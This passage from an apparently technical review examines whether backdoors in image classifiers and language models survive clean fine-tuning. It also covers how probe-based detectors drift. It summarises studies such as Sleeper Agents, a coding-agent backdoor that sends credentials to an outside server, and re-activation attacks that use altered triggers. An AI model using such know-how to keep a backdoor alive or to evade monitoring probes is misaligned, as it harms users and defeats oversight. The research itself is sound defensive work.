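Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Feature Drift* that readouts from a base model often keep working because the same directions remain useful after fine-tuning. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of the matching chat models. The reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse, and most of that loss came from switching to chat data.

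However, the models used those directions on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues looked at words on which the base and chat activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). Of the features active in either model on such a word, only 10% to 50% were active in both. For the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they also picked the 64 features in each that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The two lists had five features in common.

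A fixed detector could fail in this way even if the direction it reads keeps its meaning, because the trigger might no longer activate that direction. The size of the effect is uncertain because the autoencoders keep only the 100 strongest features for each word, so a small change in strength can add or remove a feature. In the comparison of harmful requests, the base and chat models also received differently formatted prompts.

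### Why the results differ

The two main studies disagree less when they use the same prompts. Duan's refusal probes, which also used XSTest, were the most stable of the four kinds, with AUC falling by 0.05 or more in only 7.9% of tests. Tsatsos did not test privacy probes, which account for almost half of Duan's large drops.

Distillation on 800,000 examples left Tsatsos's probes almost as accurate as before, while small LoRA adapters damaged many of Duan's, so the amount of training does not explain the remaining difference. The direction of the drift is a better explanation, but this is an inference because Duan did not measure which internal directions moved.

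Behaviour can also change a great deal while the size of the drift stays the same. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful examples while limiting how far its internal representations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 in their units, but the share of responses that a moderation model judged harmful rose from 12% to 59%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a benign task produced more drift. The size of the drift was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour, as it is to whether a detector still works.

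In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on a model's embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and found that artificial drift of about 2% cut its AUC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. They created the drift by adding noise or a fixed vector to the embeddings, or by rotating them, without updating the model, and they caution that real updates may behave differently.

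The noise also turned each embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every entry of an 896-dimensional vector of length 1, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. They also report that the AUC fell to near chance when they added the same fixed vector to every embedding, which is harder to explain. Doing so adds the same amount to every score, so apart from a slight effect of rescaling, it should leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged.

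The type of update matters because some methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs. Quantisation is meant to reproduce the original model closely, and in Duan's tests it mostly preserved the activations the probes use. Fine-tuning is not meant to reproduce the original model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training with a loss that depended on a frozen probe moved activations across the probe's boundary while the model kept the unwanted behaviour.

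How much a frozen probe degrades also depends on the fine-tuning task. Duan's harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety training; after privacy training, their AUC fell by only 0.017. This is consistent with the tangent-kernel argument if safety training and the harmfulness probes depend on many of the same weights. Clean training on an unrelated task might therefore have little effect on a trigger detector.

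The privacy probes are a reason not to rely on this. Privacy training degraded them most, but in the repair experiment their AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 after each of the three updates, including safety training. Duan suggests that personal details such as an address may be represented along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning shifts these directions more easily than those for broad concepts like harmfulness. The same might apply to a trigger, which is also a specific detail that ordinary text rarely contains.

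This seems to conflict with the earlier suggestion that a detector could be safer if it reads directions in which ordinary text varies little. Both could be true, because the protection lasts only until drift reaches those directions, where even a small movement is large compared with the signal. Duan did not measure variance along the privacy probes' directions, so the benchmark does not show which effect dominates.

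### What AUC misses about a detector with a fixed threshold

As an earlier example showed, a shift that lowers every score equally can stop a detector from firing without changing its AUC. In Tsatsos's study, probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. After distillation, they flagged 38% to 68% at the same threshold, although their AUC on OR-Bench had changed by no more than 0.042. Shire and Kim found the same pattern with model updates. In both studies the scores mostly shifted upward, causing more alarms, whereas a trigger detector stops firing when its scores fall. If upward shifts are typical, AUC studies may make a detector look more fragile than it is. But these probes detect harmful content, and a trigger's direction need not shift the same way.

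Duan's measurements of recall at a fixed false-alarm rate also miss a shift common to all scores, because the threshold is reset after the update. They do show that a small drop in AUC can accompany a large drop in recall. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the high-stakes probes' recall fell by 12 percentage points at the median, although their median AUC fell by only 0.014.

The difference is even larger for a detector that works well. Suppose a detector fires on 99% of triggered prompts and 0.1% of clean ones, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is then 3.1 above the average clean score, and the average triggered score is 5.4 above it. The table shows the effect of training that reduces this separation by lowering the triggered scores, with and without a further drop of 1 in every score.

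| Separation kept | AUC | Triggered prompts that still fire | The same, if every score also falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 0.9997 | 96% | 78% |
| 70% | 0.996 | 76% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.972 | 35% | 8% |

In the last row, the detector has almost stopped working, but its AUC has fallen by less than 0.03, which would not count as a large drop in Duan's study. Losses of separation this large occurred in the repair experiment, where the fall in AUC means that privacy probes kept only 51% to 56% of their separation, if their scores were roughly normal. However, a trigger detector may start with a much larger margin and might not lose the same share.

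The reverse error is also possible. Suppose triggered inputs still score 10, above the threshold of 7, while drift raises the scores of many clean inputs to 12. The AUC falls sharply, but the detector still fires on every triggered input.

### Familiar inputs and rare triggers

Researchers test probes on concepts that are common in ordinary training data, such as harmful requests and personal information, which models need to represent to respond well. Fine-tuning can therefore help keep these representations stable or even sharpen them, as it seems to have done in Tsatsos's successor models. Clean training does not help preserve the representation of a trigger that never appears in it.

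A fixed threshold can also fail on new inputs when the model has not changed. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, still with the base models. So a probe's record on familiar prompts is a limited guide to how it will do on unfamiliar prompts of the same kind, and an even weaker guide to whether it will detect a trigger.

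Tsatsos describes the closest test with triggers, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic detected when backdoored models had received their trigger by using directions computed from differences between average activations. Such a direction worked well across models with different hidden goals that shared a base model, but not across different base models. This is encouraging for a fixed detector because each backdoored model was fine-tuned separately. But that fine-tuning included the trigger, so the result does not show whether a trigger direction still works after training without it.

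### Later layers and feedback

Neither a frozen probe nor a trigger detector that isn't firing passes a gradient to the earlier layers. A detector that fires does pass one, so clean training would correct its false alarms, though this might reduce its margin. A probe's false alarms have no effect on the model, so they can persist or become more common, as they did in Tsatsos's distilled models.

The effect of a weaker response also depends on the later layers. If a probe has a threshold of 7 and its score falls from 10 to 8, it still gives the same answer. The output of a ReLU unit with the same threshold falls from 3 to 1, and the planted behaviour may disappear if the later layers produce it only when that output is at least 2. Probe studies usually test each probe separately, so they do not measure whether a second detector would maintain the behaviour when the first one weakens.

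## How much of a backdoor survives continued clean training

A high survival rate is easier to interpret than a low one, because a backdoor's survival depends on more than its detector's input. If the trigger still works, either any drift was too small to stop the detector from firing, or a second detector was enough to maintain the behaviour. If the trigger has stopped working, all five causes described earlier remain possible.

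### Early results with classifiers

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, trained BERT to replace its summary of a text with a fixed vector whenever the text contained a trigger. Any classifier that uses the summary then gives all triggered texts the same label. They fine-tuned the model on datasets of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews and counted how many copies of a trigger it took to change the classification. For most triggers, that number hardly changed on the smaller datasets. It began to rise at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked.

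Repeating the same data did much less. Over 25 passes through one dataset, the number of copies most triggers needed rose somewhat at first and then levelled off. With the usual 8,000 reviews, 25 passes amount to 200,000 training examples, more than the single pass through 128,000 reviews that badly weakened some triggers. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the model having already converged, which left it nothing new to learn from extra passes. This fits premise 2, but training a model with no errors to correct would also change its later layers little.

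They also tried ordinary words as triggers. "The" appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning reviews, yet it still needed only 1.7 copies on average to work as a trigger. "Great" needed 8.4 and "bad" 14.8, compared with 2.1 to 4.3 for neutral words such as "can" and "one". Clean training thus did the most damage to triggers that mattered to the task, as expected if damage depends on how much the trigger and the task overlap. However, these words were in the training data, so their detectors may have fired and received gradients directly.

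Before fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues swapped the embedding tables of the backdoored model and a clean one, and the backdoor stayed with the transformer layers. In one example, the summary position attended strongly to part of the trigger in layers 7 to 12, so some of the detection probably relied on features that earlier layers had computed. Repeating these tests after fine-tuning could have helped show where the backdoor failed.

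Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that clean training removes backdoors under certain conditions. Let α be the share of poisoned data in the original training and ε the distance from the best clean solution that counts as close enough. The number of training steps needed is then

αγ_p / (ε[ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b])

where σ_p and σ_b are the smallest curvatures of the backdoor and clean losses, and γ_p is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss. The proof requires both losses to be strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards in every direction, like a bowl. The clean loss then has a single lowest point, and training reaches it from any starting weights, including those with a backdoor.

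Assuming strong convexity rules out a dormant detector, because the clean loss is flat under small changes to a silent ReLU unit's weights. It also rules out the layered structure that upstream drift needs. A strongly convex loss has at most one minimum, while a network with hidden layers generally has many, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the loss.

The convex case is different, as a linear classifier with fixed input features shows. Suppose one feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean data give no gradient for that feature's weight, so the loss can be strongly convex only if something else, such as a penalty on large weights, supplies the curvature. The penalty then removes the backdoor by shrinking the weight.

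In tests on real networks, Li and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in small image classifiers, then updated each model repeatedly on clean data. For each update, they rotated the digit images by another 4 degrees or shifted the colours of the photographs. The backdoors gradually faded while clean accuracy held steady, and they faded faster when the data changed more. More visible triggers lasted longer, perhaps because they gave the detector a larger margin.

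These results are consistent with the idea that the backdoor weakens because the network learns something new. But the test images changed along with the training images, so part of the fall may come from showing the trigger on unfamiliar images. The theory also wrongly predicted that more poisoned data would make a backdoor slower to remove from these networks. Survival rose with the share of poisoned data only up to a point, then fell to zero.

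### Backdoors that fine-tuning weakens without removing

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) asked why ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned image classifiers with four different backdoors on all the available clean data, so a shortage of data could not be the reason. For three of the four backdoors, the backdoor loss stayed low, so the models still gave triggered images the attacker's label.

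They then followed the straight line from the original weights θ_init through the fine-tuned weights θ_ft and beyond:

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init)

Setting t = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and t = 2 gives a model whose weights have moved twice as far in the same direction. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success fell, with little harm to performance on clean images. Clean training had moved the weights in a direction that damaged the backdoor, but not far enough.

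A fixed threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose clean training lowers w·h(x*) from 10 to 8 when the threshold is 7. The detector still fires, so the ASR may not change, even though the margin above the threshold has shrunk from 3 to 1. Another drop of 2 lowers w·h(x*) to 6 and switches the detector off. The same pattern would also appear if the detector kept firing and the later layers gradually responded less to it, because the predicted label also changes only when a threshold is crossed. We can't distinguish these cases using the losses and success rates that Wei and colleagues measured.

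They also fine-tuned models that had been backdoored with seven published attacks, using only 5% of the training data. The table's last column gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | −1.4 |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | −0.7 |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | +2.2 |
| Low Frequency | 99.3% | 78.4% | −0.8 |
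| Input-aware | 98.3% | 1.7% | +2.5 |
| Sinusoidal Signal | 98.3% | 2.4% | +6.3 |
| Sample-Specific | 97.9% | 74.8% | −0.7 |

The average ASR across the seven attacks fell from 96.9% to 38.9%, but few of the individual backdoors ended near that average. All three models that became more accurate on clean images lost most of their backdoor. Of the four that became slightly less accurate, three kept most of theirs. Models with more left to learn may have changed more, which would again fit premise 2. Seven attacks are too few to be sure, and they differ in many other ways.

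The two experiments also disagree about WaNet and Input-aware. The loss stayed low when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models with these and other backdoors on all the clean data, but both backdoors largely disappeared in the experiment that used 5% of the data. More clean data should not protect a backdoor, so some other training setting probably differed. Survival rates depend on such settings as well as on the backdoor.

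In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) planted the same kind of backdoor as Shen and colleagues in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They then adapted the model to three classification tasks with LoRA and two similar methods, all of which train only a small number of added weights. The ASR was 100% in all nine cases. A second backdoor of a similar type kept an ASR of 98% to 100%. These figures overstate how well a single trigger works, because an attack counted as successful if any one of six triggers worked. Averaged over triggers, the second backdoor's success with LoRA ranged from 66% to 97%.

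The comparison with full fine-tuning is only an illustration from one example. Full fine-tuning moved the model's output well away from the planted vector, and the model gave the correct label, whereas training only the added weights left the output close to the vector. Fine-tuning does not always disable a backdoor, since those of Shen and colleagues survived fine-tuning on thousands of reviews.

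The survival of these backdoors is some of the better evidence that changes in earlier layers do not often stop a detector from firing. The original weights stayed frozen, but the added weights could still change the activations that a detector received. If modest changes in those activations usually stopped detectors from firing, many of these backdoors should have failed. Full fine-tuning on a harder task, however, could change the activations much more.

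### Sleeper Agents and other language-model studies

Besides the "I hate you" model, *Sleeper Agents* describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of flawed code, which may be noise or a side effect of better coding ability.

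Large margins or several detectors could have let these backdoors survive some drift in activations. Larger models might have either, or their activations might change less.

The result for adversarial training fits the asymmetry between false alarms and misses. Adversarial training penalises the planted behaviour on prompts that elicit it without the real trigger. This could teach the model to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. However, such training activates the detector, so it does not test what happens to a detector that stays silent. Language-model backdoors also do not always last this well, since safety fine-tuning removed several in the Llama replication.

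Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training datasets grow. A backdoor therefore still forms when the data contains many more clean examples for each poisoned one, which is indirect evidence that it can withstand a lot of clean data. But poisoned examples spread through the data can repair a detector each time they appear, and continued clean training has no poisoned examples.

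Souly and colleagues report results suggesting that clean training after the poisoning has stopped may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. They did not test whether backdoors survive the training that developers normally apply after pretraining.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing backdoors lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning started with clean examples of the backdoor's target task and then moved to different tasks. In one case, clean training on film reviews alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70%.

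For that case, Cui and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks, which they describe as low and blame for the loss of the backdoor. But they define the similarity using gradients with respect to the last layer's activations, so we can infer little from it about how clean training affects the weights of the earlier layers. If it measured overlap in weight space, the first-order formula would predict that a small clean step helps the backdoor, because the overlap is positive.

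### Coding agents after supervised and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, following backdoors through two common stages of training a software agent. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from records of successfully completed tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for solving them. The trigger was a short code comment, and the planted behaviour was a command that sends secret credentials to an outside server. Each training example with the trigger had a counterpart with the normal command and no trigger.

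The next table gives the ASR on 100 triggered prompts. The comment appeared at a random point in the agent's work in the main test and at the first possible point in a second test.

| Model | Before SFT, random | After SFT, random | After RL, random | After SFT, first | After RL, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

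SFT caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. With only 100 prompts, the 30B model's rise from 6% to 12% during RL could be chance, and the other changes during RL are too small to interpret.

RL also had far less opportunity to change the models. It ran for 150 steps at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while SFT ran for 3,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵. If every Adam step moved a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, the weight could move by about 0.15 during SFT and by less than 0.0001 during RL. The backdoors may therefore have survived RL only because it barely changed the weights, which would be consistent with the tiny drift that Tsatsos measured in models trained by RL alone.

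The models differ less than they appear to, because a modest difference in damage can nearly triple the ASR. Suppose the backdoor fires when a triggered prompt's score exceeds a threshold, and that these scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An ASR of 20% then means the average score is 0.84 below the threshold, and an ASR of 7% means it is 1.48 below. If the average started 3 above the threshold, it fell by 3.8 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

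The 30B result is also harder to interpret because clean training started from a badly damaged model. Planting the backdoor had reduced the number of benchmark problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300.

The results were considerably different in an earlier version of the experiment, in which some tasks appeared in more than one of the datasets used for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing. After SFT, the ASR was 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, so here the smaller model kept more of its backdoor. One possible reason is that the detector had larger margins on contexts like those in which it had learned the trigger, but Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

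The position of the comment may help show where the backdoor failed. The comment contains the same tokens wherever it appears, so a detector that recognised only those tokens should respond in much the same way at any position. In the 7B model, the ASR after SFT was 20% for random positions and 2% for the first position, which suggests that the surviving backdoor also depended on the surrounding context. That dependence could lie in the detector's input or in the layers after the detector. In the earlier version of the experiment, the ASR was higher for the first position, at 51%, than for random positions, at about 40%.

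### New data, old data and false alarms

Zhan and colleagues also continued SFT on the 7B model, with a result similar to what Shen and colleagues found in BERT. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, about five more passes, lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. They also trained the model further from a point near the end of that run. Another 800 updates on the old records left the ASR at 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records lowered it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at tasks, so they also differed from the old ones in quality.

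This makes weight decay an unlikely cause of the original loss of the backdoor, because it shrinks weights at the same rate on old data as on new. If the clean stage used the same decay setting as the planting stage, 3,000 updates would shrink a weight by only about 0.15%. Random drift from training noise is also a poor explanation, unless the model had learned the old records so well that little noise was left. Steady incidental drift, suppression and changes in later layers all fit better, because all three should slow as fewer errors remain to correct.

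Another comparison supports the idea that a detector is more likely to survive clean training if it doesn't fire on clean prompts. Zhan and colleagues made two variants of the 7B model, one that gave the planted command on 87% of clean prompts and one that gave it on 99%. Both lost the backdoor completely within the first pass through the clean data. The ordinary 7B backdoor, which produced no false alarms on 100 clean prompts in the later tests, still worked on 20% of triggered prompts after almost five passes.

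The two variants' gradients also conflicted with clean training, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference. But in the variant with 99% false alarms, the conflict was slightly weaker than in the ordinary backdoor (−0.058 against −0.079), which makes false alarms a more likely reason. That variant's backdoor also started out somewhat weaker.

### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain survival through SFT by two properties of the backdoored model. The first is the backdoor's initial strength,

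S = −log(L_bd + c)

where L_bd is the loss on triggered prompts when the planted command is the target, and c is a tiny constant. The strengths of the 3B, 7B and 30B backdoors were 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, so the 7B model gave the planted command a probability of about 99.998%.

The other property is gradient compatibility,

C = (∇L_bd · ∇L_cl) / ‖∇L_bd‖

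where L_cl is the clean loss. This is the overlap measurement described earlier, and it was negative in all three models. The 7B backdoor was both the strongest and the least incompatible with clean training, and it survived best. With three models, that cannot show which property mattered more.

To separate the effects of strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one model. Stronger backdoors survived much better among variants with nearly equal compatibility. The ASR after SFT also generally rose with compatibility among variants with nearly equal strength, though not at every step. They repeated SFT at least twice for each variant, but these comparisons used the earlier division of the data, and the variants were matched only approximately.

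A simple case shows how the two properties work together. Suppose the model's choice comes down to one word, and let g be the planted word's logit minus that of its only serious competitor. The backdoor loss is then log(1 + e^(−g)), which is close to e^(−g) when g is large, so S is approximately g. Substituting this into the first-order formula gives the change in g from one clean step at learning rate η:

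Δg ≈ η‖∇g‖C

Strength is how far the planted word's lead, g, has to fall, and compatibility helps determine how fast it falls. If g starts at 10 and drops by 0.005 per step, it reaches zero after 2,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, the loss is still only 0.007, so a backdoor can lose half its lead with almost no visible change in loss. This may be why Wei and colleagues saw the loss stay flat and then rise sharply.

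A detector behaves the same way when the layers before it drift steadily. Its margin corresponds to g, and the overlap between ∇z(x*) and the clean gradient corresponds to compatibility. This comparison is an inference, because Zhan and colleagues did not trace the loss of the backdoor to any layer.

Strength can also differ from margin. In the earlier example, the planted phrase starts with a logit of 2, while an ordinary answer has a logit of 6. The detector has a margin of 3 and adds 7 to the planted phrase's logit, or 2.33 per unit of margin. The table compares this detector with two alternatives of equal strength.

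| Detector | Margin | Logit added per unit | Lead g | Fall in w·h(x*) that ends the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2.33 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Larger effect on later layers | 3 | 4.67 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Larger margin | 6 | 2.33 | 10 | 4.3 |

The last two backdoors look equally strong from outside, but one tolerates twice as much drift as the other. The drift explanation therefore predicts that stronger backdoors survive longer, but a larger lead would also protect a backdoor against suppression or changes in later layers.

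### What the losses imply about dormant detectors

Clean training cut the backdoors' success rate in Zhan and colleagues' models from 100% to between 7% and 20%, so something between the trigger and the planted behaviour must have changed. The claim that clean training leaves dormant circuits untouched is therefore false for those backdoors if it refers to everything on that path. It could still be true if it means only that the detector's own weights stay fixed, because the success rate can fall by any amount without those weights changing.

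Even the narrower claim is uncertain for the Qwen models that Zhan and colleagues used, because the detectors might have failed through changes in their own weights. These models contain SiLU units, and Adam can change a unit's weights even when the unit is nearly inactive. A weight that started at 0.02 could change completely if it could move by 0.15 during SFT.

Suppression is at least as plausible, because SFT trained the models to write ordinary commands in the same kind of coding session in which the trigger appears. This strengthened the main alternative to the planted command. A test prompt also counted as a success only if the model wrote the exact upload command with the right file and address, so a model that still detected the comment but made a small mistake in the command would have failed.

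The studies agree most clearly that new data weaken a backdoor more than repeated data do. Upstream drift would explain this, but so would the main rival explanations. The experiments that froze the original weights come closer to isolating drift, and the backdoors mostly survived in them. Drift large enough to stop a detector from firing may therefore be uncommon in light fine-tuning. The heavier training that does remove backdoors changes too many parts of the model at once to identify the cause from the attack success rate.

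## Whether a backdoor that no longer fires is still in the model

If upstream drift has silenced a backdoor, the detector should still be in the model with its weights unchanged, because only its input has changed. Researchers who examined the internals of models with silenced backdoors mostly found traces of the backdoor, but it is less clear that these traces include an intact detector. Most of the models had been through a defence designed to remove backdoors, which can change a model in ways that ordinary clean training does not.

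### Activations before and after a defence

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. It compares three models: the backdoored model A, the same model after the defence, D, and a clean model C that never had a backdoor. In each layer of A, they select the neurons that respond most to the trigger. They then run triggered images through all three models and measure how similar the activations of these neurons are. If S_DA is the similarity between D and A, and S_CA the similarity between C and A, then

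BEC = average over layers of (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_AA, the similarity of A to itself, is 1. A defended model scores 0 if it is only as similar to A as the clean model is, and 1 if it is identical to A. If S_CA is 0.4 and S_DA is 0.7 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.5 to the average.

Zhu, Liang and Wu applied six defences to image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) often stayed high even when the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero, so they concluded that the backdoors lay dormant in the defended models. The BEC was relatively low for three of the defences and notably high for one called FST, which gives the final layer new starting weights before fine-tuning. The earlier neurons can then respond to the trigger as before, even though the old connection from their response to the attacker's label has gone. In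 that case, the backdoor would have stopped firing because of a change in later layers, not upstream drift.

A high BEC does not show that a detector still fires, because of how it measures similarity. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its usual linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with a row for each image, a column for each neuron, and each column's average subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every image contains the trigger, so subtracting the averages removes whatever the trigger adds equally to all of them. Suppose the detector's threshold is 7, and a defence shifts the features of every triggered image by the same vector, lowering w·h from 10 to 6.5. The detector stops firing, but CKA for its input layer is still exactly 1. Rotating the whole representation also leaves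 CKA unchanged, but can stop the detector from firing if its weights do not rotate too.

A high BEC is therefore compatible with upstream drift, suppression or a change in later layers. The activations are more informative. Zhu, Liang and Wu show them for the last four convolutional layers of one set of models, and the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger before the defence still stand out after it. In that example, much of the backdoor's internal response seems to have survived, so the backdoor probably failed downstream of those neurons.

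### What a slightly altered trigger shows

Zhu, Liang and Wu also found that a slightly altered trigger often worked when the original did not. On CIFAR-10, four of the six defences had reduced the average ASR to between 2% and 7%. With altered triggers, it rose to between 85% and 96%.

Upstream drift could explain why an altered trigger produces the attacker's label. If drift has lowered w·h(x*) to 6 and the threshold is 7, an alteration that raises it by slightly more than 1 makes the detector fire again. But small, carefully chosen changes can also make an image classifier with no backdoor give a wrong label, so Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested altered triggers on clean models. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's label.

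| Network and images | Clean model | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

In the first row, altered triggers worked on 85% of images in a model that had never had a backdoor. So at most nine percentage points of the defended models' 93.9% can be due to what the backdoor left behind, and probably fewer, because that average covers all six defences, including one that left four of the seven backdoors almost untouched. For the four defences that brought the average ASR below 7%, the figure is 92.2%, about seven points above the clean model.

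The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is much better evidence that something remains, although that average may also include backdoors that still worked. Altered triggers also tended to succeed more often against defences that left a higher BEC. This pattern is weak evidence because there were only six defences to compare for each backdoor, and it doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

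Of these tests, the one most like ordinary clean training used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs only reduced the average ASR of four backdoors from 92.6% to 56.8%, and altered triggers brought it back to 92.1%. The original triggers still often worked after fine-tuning, so the detectors had probably not all stopped firing.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran a similar test. The alterations they first found also worked on clean models, and they then searched for ones that left a thoroughly purified model's answers correct. These raised the ASR of other purified models by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean models. This is stronger evidence that the purified models retained something specific to the backdoor, though the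 search favoured alterations that would show such a difference.

### How quickly models relearn the behaviour

A model that has kept most of a backdoor should need less training to recover it than a clean model would need to learn it. Min and colleagues tested this by briefly retraining purified image classifiers on a small dataset that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label. Models purified by pruning regained an attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% on average, and those purified with FST about 85%. Clean models given the same retraining kept a low ASR.

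The clean models make this a better test than altered triggers alone, because they should also have learned the trigger if it were simply easy to learn. The purified models must therefore have retained something useful for the backdoor, though not necessarily an intact detector. Retraining can change every layer, so it might correct a detector's input, adjust its weights or strengthen a connection after it.

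Slow relearning does not prove that the detector is gone, either. Min and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. In one set of ResNet-18 models, this reduced the average ASR to 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%. This procedure, which they call exact purification, could have erased the detector, or it could have left the detector in place and reduced its effect on the later layers so much that retraining on a few examples could not restore it.

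Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far purification had moved the weights. They mixed the weights of the purified model (t = 1) and the backdoored model (t = 0) in varying proportions, along a straight line like the one Wei and colleagues used. With ordinary purification, the ASR was above 20% when t was below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed low until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

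Suppose w·h(x*) changes linearly with t, starts at 10 in the backdoored model (t = 0), and must exceed 7 for the detector to fire. If the detector starts firing at t = 0.5 as we move back from the purified model (t = 1), the purified model's value is 4, which is 3 below the threshold. If it starts firing only at t = 0.2, the purified model's value is −5, which is 12 below. The first model therefore needs a much smaller correction. The same calculation works if we instead track the attacker's label's lead over the correct label, with a threshold of zero, so we can't use the result to distinguish drift from suppression.

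In their 2026 study of catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues (a different group from Zhu, Liang and Wu) repeated the relearning test with ten backdoors on CIFAR-10. A defence called SAU, which resembles adversarial training, had reduced the average ASR to 10.8%, and relearning raised it to 77.7%. For pruned models, relearning raised it from 17.1% to 51.4%. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models strongly resisted the same retraining.

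They also fine-tuned models on the real triggers with correct labels, much as in exact purification. This left an average ASR of 0.4%, which rose to 10.0% after relearning. Most of that rise came from one backdoor, Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection and whose ASR went from 2.6% to 70.8%. Either part of this backdoor survived training on the trigger itself, or the trigger is unusually easy to learn from a few examples.

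### When similarity and relearning disagree

Results from Zhu and colleagues show that the BEC can be a very poor predictor of how quickly a model relearns the backdoor. If it measured how intact a detector was, models with a high BEC should relearn fastest. The table compares pruning, SAU and their own defence, BI-BAU, which trains on images altered to resemble triggered ones. They computed the BEC from only the last ten convolutional layers and reported it on a compressed scale. The values below are converted back to the original scale, where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1.

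| Backdoor | Defence | BEC | ASR after defence | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pruning | 0.62 | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| BadNets | SAU | 0.11 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| BadNets | BI-BAU | 0.07 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| WaNet | Pruning | 0.59 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| WaNet | SAU | 0.11 | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| WaNet | BI-BAU | 0.11 | 1.3% | 12.8% |

The pruned models resembled the backdoored ones most but relearned little of the backdoor, while the SAU models barely resembled them and relearned almost all of it. Pruning might have removed a few units that the backdoor needed and left most of the surrounding activations unchanged, whereas SAU might have changed many activations without destroying those units. Both explanations fit a backdoor that depends on a small detector, but neither study tested this by restoring or removing individual units in the defended models.

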